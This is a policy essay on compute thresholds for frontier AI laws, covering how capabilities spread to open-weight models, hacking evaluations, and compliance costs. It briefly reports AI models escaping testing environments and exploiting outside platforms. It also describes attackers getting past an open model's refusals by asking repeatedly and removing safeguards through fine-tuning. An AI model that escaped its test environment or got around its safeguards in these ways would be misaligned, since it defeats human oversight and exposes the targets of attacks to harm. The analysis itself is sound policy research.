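The simplest way to keep a threshold current is for legislators to review it regularly and amend the law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by January 2027, but the department can't make the changes itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill to satisfy its opponents.

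A review can quickly lead to a proposal when politicians are alarmed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced an expert report on the state's AI safety laws, which Newsom's administration published in November 2026. The report followed dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It recommended mandatory standards, independent oversight and emergency shutdown powers. Legislators introduced AB 1 less than three weeks later.

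Passing a bill takes longer. California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, so if AB 1 passes in 2027 on the usual timetable, its lower threshold would apply from January 2028, two years after SB 53 came into force. At the slowest estimated rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold in those two years, and the lower threshold would roughly offset that. At sixfold a year, it would fall 36-fold, and California would need a threshold of about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP to cover the same abilities as in January 2026.

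### Power to change the number

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by letting an agency change the threshold. The European Commission can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. If the compute needed for an ability falls sixfold a year, it would fall by 36 to 59 percent during the three to six months allowed for objections. Two years of delay would cause a much larger error, but the Commission also needs time to prepare the act. By December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP.

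Kumar and Manning note that American export officials could also adjust the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, which also ended the officials' power to update its threshold.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set a new compute threshold by regulation from 2027. If the agency did nothing, the original threshold would have stayed in force.

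But the bill also exempted any model whose training compute cost less than $100 million, and the agency couldn't change that, however low it set the compute threshold. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, $100 million buys between 1.8 × 10^25 and 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill adjusted the dollar figure for inflation each year, and $100 million buys more FLOP as chips improve, so the exemption would have covered larger runs over time. A cost test protects small developers, but it also prevents the regulator from covering models with a dangerous ability once they cost less than the cutoff to train.

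SB 27, another California bill introduced on the same day as AB 1, would give the government far more discretion. It would restrict how much of their computing the largest companies can use for AI research, and officials could change those limits over time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the restrictions would apply to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. Mowshowitz endorses this bill too, but writes that a year earlier he would have been put off by the risk of officials using such powers badly or too aggressively.

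An agency with delegated power to lower a threshold in a few months can usually raise it just as fast, perhaps because the industry has lobbied it or a new government dislikes the law. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting the agency move the number only within set limits and requiring it to publish its reasons. If the threshold only triggers a duty to report and test models, setting it too high or too low is fairly easy to correct, so the gain in speed seems worth the risk. A badly chosen number has much more serious consequences under a ban or a licensing rule, so legislators have a better reason to keep the decision themselves in those cases.

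### A threshold that moves by itself

A relative threshold doesn't have to be reset each time the frontier moves. For example, the law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would rise each year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they are released.

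The stable count depends on the leading developers' largest training runs staying fairly close in size. In 2025 Epoch AI projected, in its median scenario, 11 notable models a year within a tenth of the largest run by 2030. Its other scenarios ranged from 3, if only one or two developers could afford to keep up, to 56, if investment spread widely.

One very large run can also exempt most of the field. Until February 2025, the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, so a one-tenth rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month as Grok-3, at 3.4 × 10^25. Both were leading models, and both would have fallen below the threshold because another company trained a much larger one. The regulator could reduce such jumps by basing the threshold on the average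 of the five largest runs, or by limiting how far it can rise in a year.

Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which their rivals may keep secret. A regulator that received every large developer's FLOP totals could announce the threshold once a year, and a company could then rely on the figure in force when its run began.

A more basic problem is that a relative threshold only goes up. It keeps the rule from covering too many models, but it also exempts more of the models that have caught up with last year's leaders using less compute. One-tenth of GPT-6 Astra's compute is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the American state threshold, so a relative rule would currently miss most of the same Claude models. If the largest run grew 4.3-fold in the next year, the threshold would rise to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

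A government could use a relative threshold for its most expensive duties, such as outside audits, and a lower fixed threshold for reporting a run. The auditors' workload would then stay fairly steady, and the regulator would still hear about models that fall between the two thresholds. The regulator would also need the power to lower the fixed threshold. If 10^25 FLOP is the right reporting threshold today and training methods become six times as efficient each year, the equivalent at the end of 2027 will be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

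## What dangers arise below the threshold?

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model for several reasons. A smaller developer may have matched last year's leading models using less compute. The model may be specialised, trained on protein or DNA sequences for instance, and need little compute. Or someone may have altered a model that another company trained and released. A government that watches only the largest runs mostly leaves these models alone. It is relying on having enough time to prepare after a danger first appears at the frontier and before it spreads to other developers.

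### How abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this spread with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts that money into operations at current chip prices, and f_a converts those operations into performance, p, with current training methods. Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

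Pilz and colleagues distinguish the access effect, which is the falling cost of a given ability, from the performance effect, which is the rising ability that a given budget buys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls tenfold a year. A company with $100 million to spend can reach it in one year, and a company with $1 million can reach it in three. After those three years, a leader spending $1 billion can build a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. Leaders therefore keep reaching new abilities first, including dangerous ones, while older abilities spread to companies with less money.

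In practice, leaders have also widened their lead by raising their budgets faster than others and keeping their best methods secret. The lead shrinks when useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had little left to gain and everyone else could catch up. Misuse can have a similar ceiling. An attacker who wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs a model good enough to beat that hospital's defences. Better models don't help the hospital unless someone uses them to protect it.

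The simple version of the model also assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. That assumption fails as soon as a developer releases a model's weights or someone steals them.

### How far behind the followers are

For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 95 days.

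Other researchers use different tests. Epoch AI compares scores on its capabilities index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, some with secret questions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking, as does Barry's analysis in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports how long frontier performance takes to reach a consumer computer.

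| What the researchers compared | Lag behind the closed frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, at release in November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Overall score of Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, at release in December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |
| Capabilities index, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
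| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking tests, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking tests, GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Models that fit on one consumer graphics card (August 2025) | A year or less | Epoch AI |

Developers can tune a model for public tests, which probably explains why the lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice as long. Raschka's 64-day figure may therefore understate how far K3.1 Pro is behind the frontier. AISI thinks the gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's current range, but it uses a different index, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the gap has widened again.

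All these figures measure the time between public releases. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that hears about those models before release has more warning than the public.

Open weights also don't mean that anyone can run a model. As Martindale (2026) points out in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, Kimi K3 needs serious hardware to run at scale. Stored at the precision commonly used in training, its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes and would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those chips would cost $105 to $210 an hour at the prices Denain and Wu assume. Compressed versions need fewer chips. Although a student couldn't run the model at home, a criminal group could afford to rent the hardware.

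Smaller models can run at home. A gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the most capable models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of Epoch AI's 2025 analysis on the Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in everyday use, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

### A follower near the frontier

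Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. On Artificial Analysis's index it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

Moonshot has not published the training compute for K3.1 Pro. The closest guide is Kimi K3, which is in the same size class. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese article on how Moonshot trained K3, notes that the company also did not disclose the number of training tokens, chips or chip-hours.

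Moonshot did publish the number of training tokens for an earlier model, K2. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens and 32 billion active parameters, which gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. If K3 used the same number of tokens, its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as K2, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

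The hardware suggests a similar figure. 腾讯科技 guesses that Moonshot had several thousand Nvidia Hopper chips. If it used 5,000 of them for 90 days, Denain and Wu's assumptions imply between 6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure could be higher. Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the US government says Moonshot also bought newer Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. K3.1 Pro had either further training on top of this or a run of its own. Even so, K3.1 Pro may well be below 10^26 FLOP, in which case it would not count as a frontier model under California's definition.

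Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement-learning exercises. The model then scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 percent (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). But its predecessor had scored only 33 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Other improvements to the model added far more hacking ability than these measures removed, perhaps because Moonshot kept the general coding skills that hacking also needs.

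Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model slightly behind the best closed models meets that standard, but it can still be dangerous to anyone whose defences were inadequate against earlier closed models.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested K3 in July, before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On average, the strongest American models turned 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, but K3 managed none.

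The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

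### Learning from the leaders' models

Distillation may help explain why followers stay so close. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

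Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from using US models to train their own. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw the practice as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The public evidence on K3 fits the second view better. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, attributed K3 to good work on data, algorithms, network design and training environments, done with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic have. 腾讯科技 reports that changes of this kind made K3's training almost 2.5 times as efficient.

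Distillation may also have contributed to K3's weak hacking scores, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. One plausible explanation is that a student model learns from its teacher's answers, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. If so, safeguards on the leading models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to models outside the rules. Frontier regulation would then protect people from some small developers' models without covering those developers. This effect would fade as trailing developers learned to produce their own training material.

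### Specialised biological models

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but make an exception for some specialised tools. An early version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. That was a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar design tools could be very useful to someone making biological weapons.

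A run of 10^20 FLOP is a millionth of the American states' threshold. At Denain and Wu's prices it would cost between $120 and $560, and a single A100 chip at full speed could finish it in less than four days. Regulators can't use cloud records to tell a job of that size from the ordinary work of thousands of laboratories. Even the 10^23 threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order was a thousand times too high to include it. A threshold low enough to cover biological models this small would also cover much harmless medical research.

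Specialised models also lack a clear leader. General-purpose models reach new abilities first at a few rich companies, where a government can test them and warn others, but a specialised model with a dangerous ability could come first from a university group or a small firm. Although the access effect still applies, there may be no earlier, larger run from which a government could have learned of the danger. The case for watching the frontier assumes that such a run exists, so watching it offers little protection here.

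Developers of these models need data as well as compute. Pilz and colleagues note that performance in many specialised fields depends heavily on good data, which can be scarce. Restricting access to the small amount of biological data most useful for weapons might therefore achieve more than counting FLOP, and would leave most research unaffected. It would be less effective for data that researchers have already published.

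Someone still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work to turn a computer design into a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues argue that controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA could prevent an attack even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. These checks apply whether the buyer used a large model, a small one or no AI at all. They deserve particular attention because better models may not protect people once someone has made a harmful agent. A very capable protein model, for example, might not find a cure for an agent that a weaker model had helped to design.

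### Modified copies

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't control what others do with them. Applied Compute, for example, describes its own training runs on the released weights of Kimi K3. Such work is usually legitimate and is one of the main benefits of open models. But the same access lets someone remove the model's safeguards, usually with too little new training to reach any threshold.

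*Beyond Training*, the 2026 paper on governing models in use, separates controls inside a model from controls outside it. Fine-tuning can remove internal controls, such as a trained habit of refusing harmful requests. External controls, such as a service that monitors users and bans some of them, can still work after fine-tuning, but only if people use the model through that service. Someone who runs a copy on private machines avoids them.

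An attacker may not need to modify the model. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused its hacking tasks, but that asking again a few times got around the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests. Moonshot later decided to filter the training data, which is probably harder to undo than refusal training because anyone who wants the missing skills back has to teach them to the model again. But a determined group could try, since plenty of material on hacking is public.

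Developers also cannot recall copies of an open model. If they discover a weakness in a safeguard, they can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. The developer of a closed model can fix the safeguard or withdraw the model.

### Harm so far

The clearest evidence of actual harm comes from hacking. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to AI models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

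This harm is serious, but far from the catastrophes that frontier laws mainly address. Some of it also comes from models that the rules cover. Resold access may be to a closed model whose developer already has legal duties, so lowering the threshold would do nothing about that part of the harm.

AISI's prices help to explain the persistence. One attempt at its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in the tests, but a criminal who can choose among thousands of poorly protected targets may do better with many weak attempts than with one strong one.

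### Is the warning long enough?

Supporters of frontier regulation accept that dangerous abilities will spread, but argue that the delay before they do is still valuable. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting who develops or obtains an ability becomes less practical as the number of developers grows. They want society also to learn to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and repair the damage. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users a critical period, and AISI describes the lag in hacking abilities as time for defenders to prepare.

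For hacking, that period is now about four to seven months. A software company with early access to the best closed models can use them to find flaws in its own products, and several months is a reasonable time to fix the most serious ones. This defence works much less well for old software that nobody maintains.

Security fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It produced attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. A six-month lead at the frontier doesn't protect users here, because attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Users are exposed from the time a fix is published until it is installed on their computers. A browser maker can shorten that time,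 or keep the fix secret until the update is ready.

Other defenders move more slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Legislation takes longer still. California's AB 1 would probably take effect about 14 months after the expert report that preceded it. In that time, open models could catch up with the leading closed models' hacking abilities two or three times.

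There may be even less time to prepare defences against biological threats. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, a record. Most of the lags measured for open models are shorter than that, and a specialised biological model might have no lag at all.

The delay is therefore long enough for well-run organisations to carry out plans they have already made, but too short for a government that starts designing a defence only when a dangerous model comes out. This makes reports before release very valuable. If a developer tells the government about a new hacking ability three months before it releases the model, the government has seven months' warning instead of four. A duty to report only at release would lose those three extra months.

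The estimates also assume that followers must catch up on their own. If a leading company published the weights of its best model, or if someone stole them, the warning time would disappear. Frontier rules that improve security at the few largest developers therefore help preserve the time everyone else has to prepare, even if the rules don't cover small developers.

AISI also cautions that past lags between closed and open models may not predict future ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. AISI couldn't tell from its measurements of GLM-5.2 how soon an open model would match them.

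### Measures that reach small actors

A government can reduce these dangers without inspecting training runs. DNA suppliers can screen orders, as Pilz and colleagues propose. Cloud companies can check who is renting enough hardware to run a very large model, and refuse service to customers who use it for attacks. *Beyond Training* lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and finds that 15 rely on technology that major providers already sell or operate. It doesn't rate any of them as adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. This approach also misses models on private computers.

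Governments can also test open models once they exist. Britain and the United States jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, within about a week of its announcement and without knowing its FLOP count. The assessment was preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the two countries' institutes could run. The institutes also had no power to delay the release. But the results gave defenders a rough picture of what attackers would soon be able to do. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of models for hacking risk reportedly didn't cover open ones. That seems a mistake, since testing open models requires so little from the developer.

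Preventing the release of dangerous weights is harder. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it. China's draft export controls are narrower. Baptista reports that they would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that help find flaws. These rules would depend on what a system is for, so they could apply to a small model as easily as to a large one. But a general coding model that is also good at hacking would be hard to classify.

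Defenders can use open models too. Cisco has released open models that search code for flaws, and Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. Both may be right, but about different organisations. A technology company can start using a new defensive tool in days, while a small hospital may first need money and outside help. Since good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the British agency saw, paying for that help would probably prevent more of today's harm than adding small developers to a register of training runs.

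## Who bears the cost of the rules, and who is spared?

Registration would cost small developers money as well as time. Defenders of a high compute threshold say it spares startups, academics and most other companies, because only rich developers reach it. Critics say safety rules create fixed costs that a rich laboratory can easily pay but a smaller competitor may struggle to meet. These claims mostly concern different companies, since the threshold helps everyone well below it, while the fixed costs matter most to the smallest developers just above it.

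Laws can also spread the cost along the supply chain. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, as CSIS notes, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also placed duties on auditors and companies that provide computing power. Cloud companies would probably have passed some of that expense on to their customers, including those far below the threshold.

### What compliance might cost

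People who argue about frontier rules seldom estimate what the rules would cost. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers requiring developers to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. It accepts that this would raise developers' costs, but argues that the duty would fall only on well-resourced companies, which could absorb them. Belfield similarly expected compliance to add only a small fraction to what frontier developers already spend. Both are judgements about who can pay, made without measuring the cost.

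The European Commission estimated the cost of broader rules when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. It expected the requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system priced at €170,000. Compliance checks would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5 to 9 percent of the price. The Commission made this forecast before the law existed, and costs could be much higher than average for a small company with only one product.

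Suppose a developer employs ten people, at $300,000 a year each, to comply with frontier rules by writing its safety framework, running tests and filing reports. The table compares that $3 million a year with the cost of training runs, at the prices Denain and Wu assume, and with some larger sums.

| Compared with | Amount | $3 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^25 FLOP | $12 million to $56 million | 5 to 25 percent |
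| One run of 10^26 FLOP | $120 million to $560 million | 0.5 to 2.5 percent |
| MiniMax's research computing, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 2 percent |
| Yearly revenue at the cutoff in American state laws | $500 million | 0.6 percent |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | Almost $40 billion a year | Under 0.01 percent |

Relative to the cost of the training run, the same team is ten times as expensive for a run of 10^25 FLOP as for one of 10^26. But it is better to compare the team's cost with a developer's whole budget than with a single run, because most research computing goes to other work. For MiniMax, which can afford a few runs of 10^25 FLOP, $3 million would be annoying but probably not crippling.

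The gap between leaders and followers in the relative cost of compliance is likely to grow. Belfield gives training costs of $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per frontier model by late 2027. The hypothetical compliance team would cost 0.1 to 0.3 percent of that amount. Meanwhile, cheaper chips reduce the price of a 10^25 FLOP run, so the team's cost rises as a share of the cost of the smallest run that a fixed threshold covers.

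Salaries may not be the main cost. Rules that require strong security could force a developer to rebuild much of its computer system, although any company with valuable weights would want some of that protection anyway. Delay could cost even more. If a company with $500 million in yearly revenue had to hold back a new product for a month, it could lose up to $42 million, or 14 times the cost of the compliance team, but only if all its sales depended on that product.

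David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, argued in August 2026 that mandatory testing would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States relative to China. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replied that regulated industries can still be competitive. It repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, and noted that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

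Restaurants show that safety rules and competition can coexist, but they don't need an inspector's approval each time they change the menu. A frontier AI law is likely to cost far more if it requires approval before each release, as the proposed MONITOR Act would.

### Revenue floors and tiered duties

Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a company can afford. A startup might spend most of its capital on one large run and have little left for lawyers and testers. A revenue floor would exempt such a company from some or all duties until its sales reach a set amount. With a floor of $500 million, the hypothetical compliance team would cost a covered company at most 0.6 percent of its revenue.

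Tiered duties reduce the jump in costs at the threshold. Both SB 53 and the original FRONTIER Act reserve their most expensive duties for the largest developers. The government still learns about a startup's frontier model, but the startup doesn't have to pay for the same oversight as Google.

Most academics need neither protection. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, a university with 300 H800 chips would have to run them continuously for three to seven years to reach even 10^25 FLOP.

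A revenue floor can also spare a rich laboratory that has a dangerous model but no sales yet. Anthropic (2026) tried to fix this in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover a developer of models above 10^25 FLOP if it either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory with no sales that spent $900 million a year would still be exempt, although that sum could pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP even at Denain and Wu's highest price.

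This framework would require covered companies to publish a risk report at least every six months, certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework, and test their defences against theft. An independent evaluator would examine their models and publish a review. A large company could spread much of this work over many models, while a company with one model would need most of the same staff.

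The EU's threshold applies regardless of a developer's revenue. A small developer that crosses it can contest its classification, but preparing that case also costs money.

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, whether it measures FLOP, revenue or spending.

### The leaked bill

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold an acceptable starting point. By June 2026 it wanted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and both opponents and supporters of stronger regulation attacked the draft.

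Sacks objected to the draft bill's threshold, which classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

That seems exaggerated. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found only 12 developers worldwide with models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The number is growing, but most technology startups build products on other companies' models and never attempt a run that size. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework. If the bill kept the framework's revenue and spending tests, it would exempt nearly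 every startup.

Sacks's concern would be more justified if the law counted the original training compute when a company modifies someone else's model. A company that earned more than $500 million from a product built on a large open model could then have all the duties after only a little training of its own. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting only the compute each company used, as California's definition of a frontier developer does.

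Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

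Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden parts of state law on frontier AI and given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim praised its provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research, though.

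Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. A developer could choose and pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

This objection conflicts with Sacks's. Cheap audits would keep costs down for smaller developers, but they might find very little. Licensed evaluators with strict standards would probably charge more, and a fixed fee would burden the smallest covered company most. Congress could reduce the conflict by funding evaluations with public money or a common industry fund. Anthropic suggests both in its June framework. The largest developers could then contribute more without choosing their own auditors.

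Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state law to give the states a clearer role. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking a model, but agreed it shouldn't be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. He argues that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and go to court later, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

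Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the bill's risk thresholds. He meant the amounts of death and damage that would justify blocking a model, not the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP that Sacks had criticised.

### Sacks's 10^27 and Anthropic's disclosure

The argument about compute resumed on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter asking Congress to regulate frontier AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

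Sacks responded the same day. He said that leading models used about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also cover much less capable ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than their richer competitors. He did not estimate those costs.

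Four days later Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The proposed threshold is less than a factor of ten below what those models used, rather than a factor of a hundred. Sacks's figure of 10^27 fits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's largest models may also have used more than 10^26. But 10^27 is closer to the top of the range than to a typical leading model.

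The disclosure weakens Sacks's claim that a 10^25 FLOP threshold is far below the frontier. It also makes his concern about startups a little more plausible, because a competitive model may cost less to train than outsiders had thought. At Denain and Wu's prices, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP costs between $60 million and $280 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. But if that startup's model is as capable as Anthropic's, it could be just as dangerous. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt the startup's model, along with some of Anthropic's. A revenue floor or a tier with lighter requirements could spare the startup while keeping Anthropic covered.

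### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a broader accusation in October 2025, a year before the bill leaked. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming startups.

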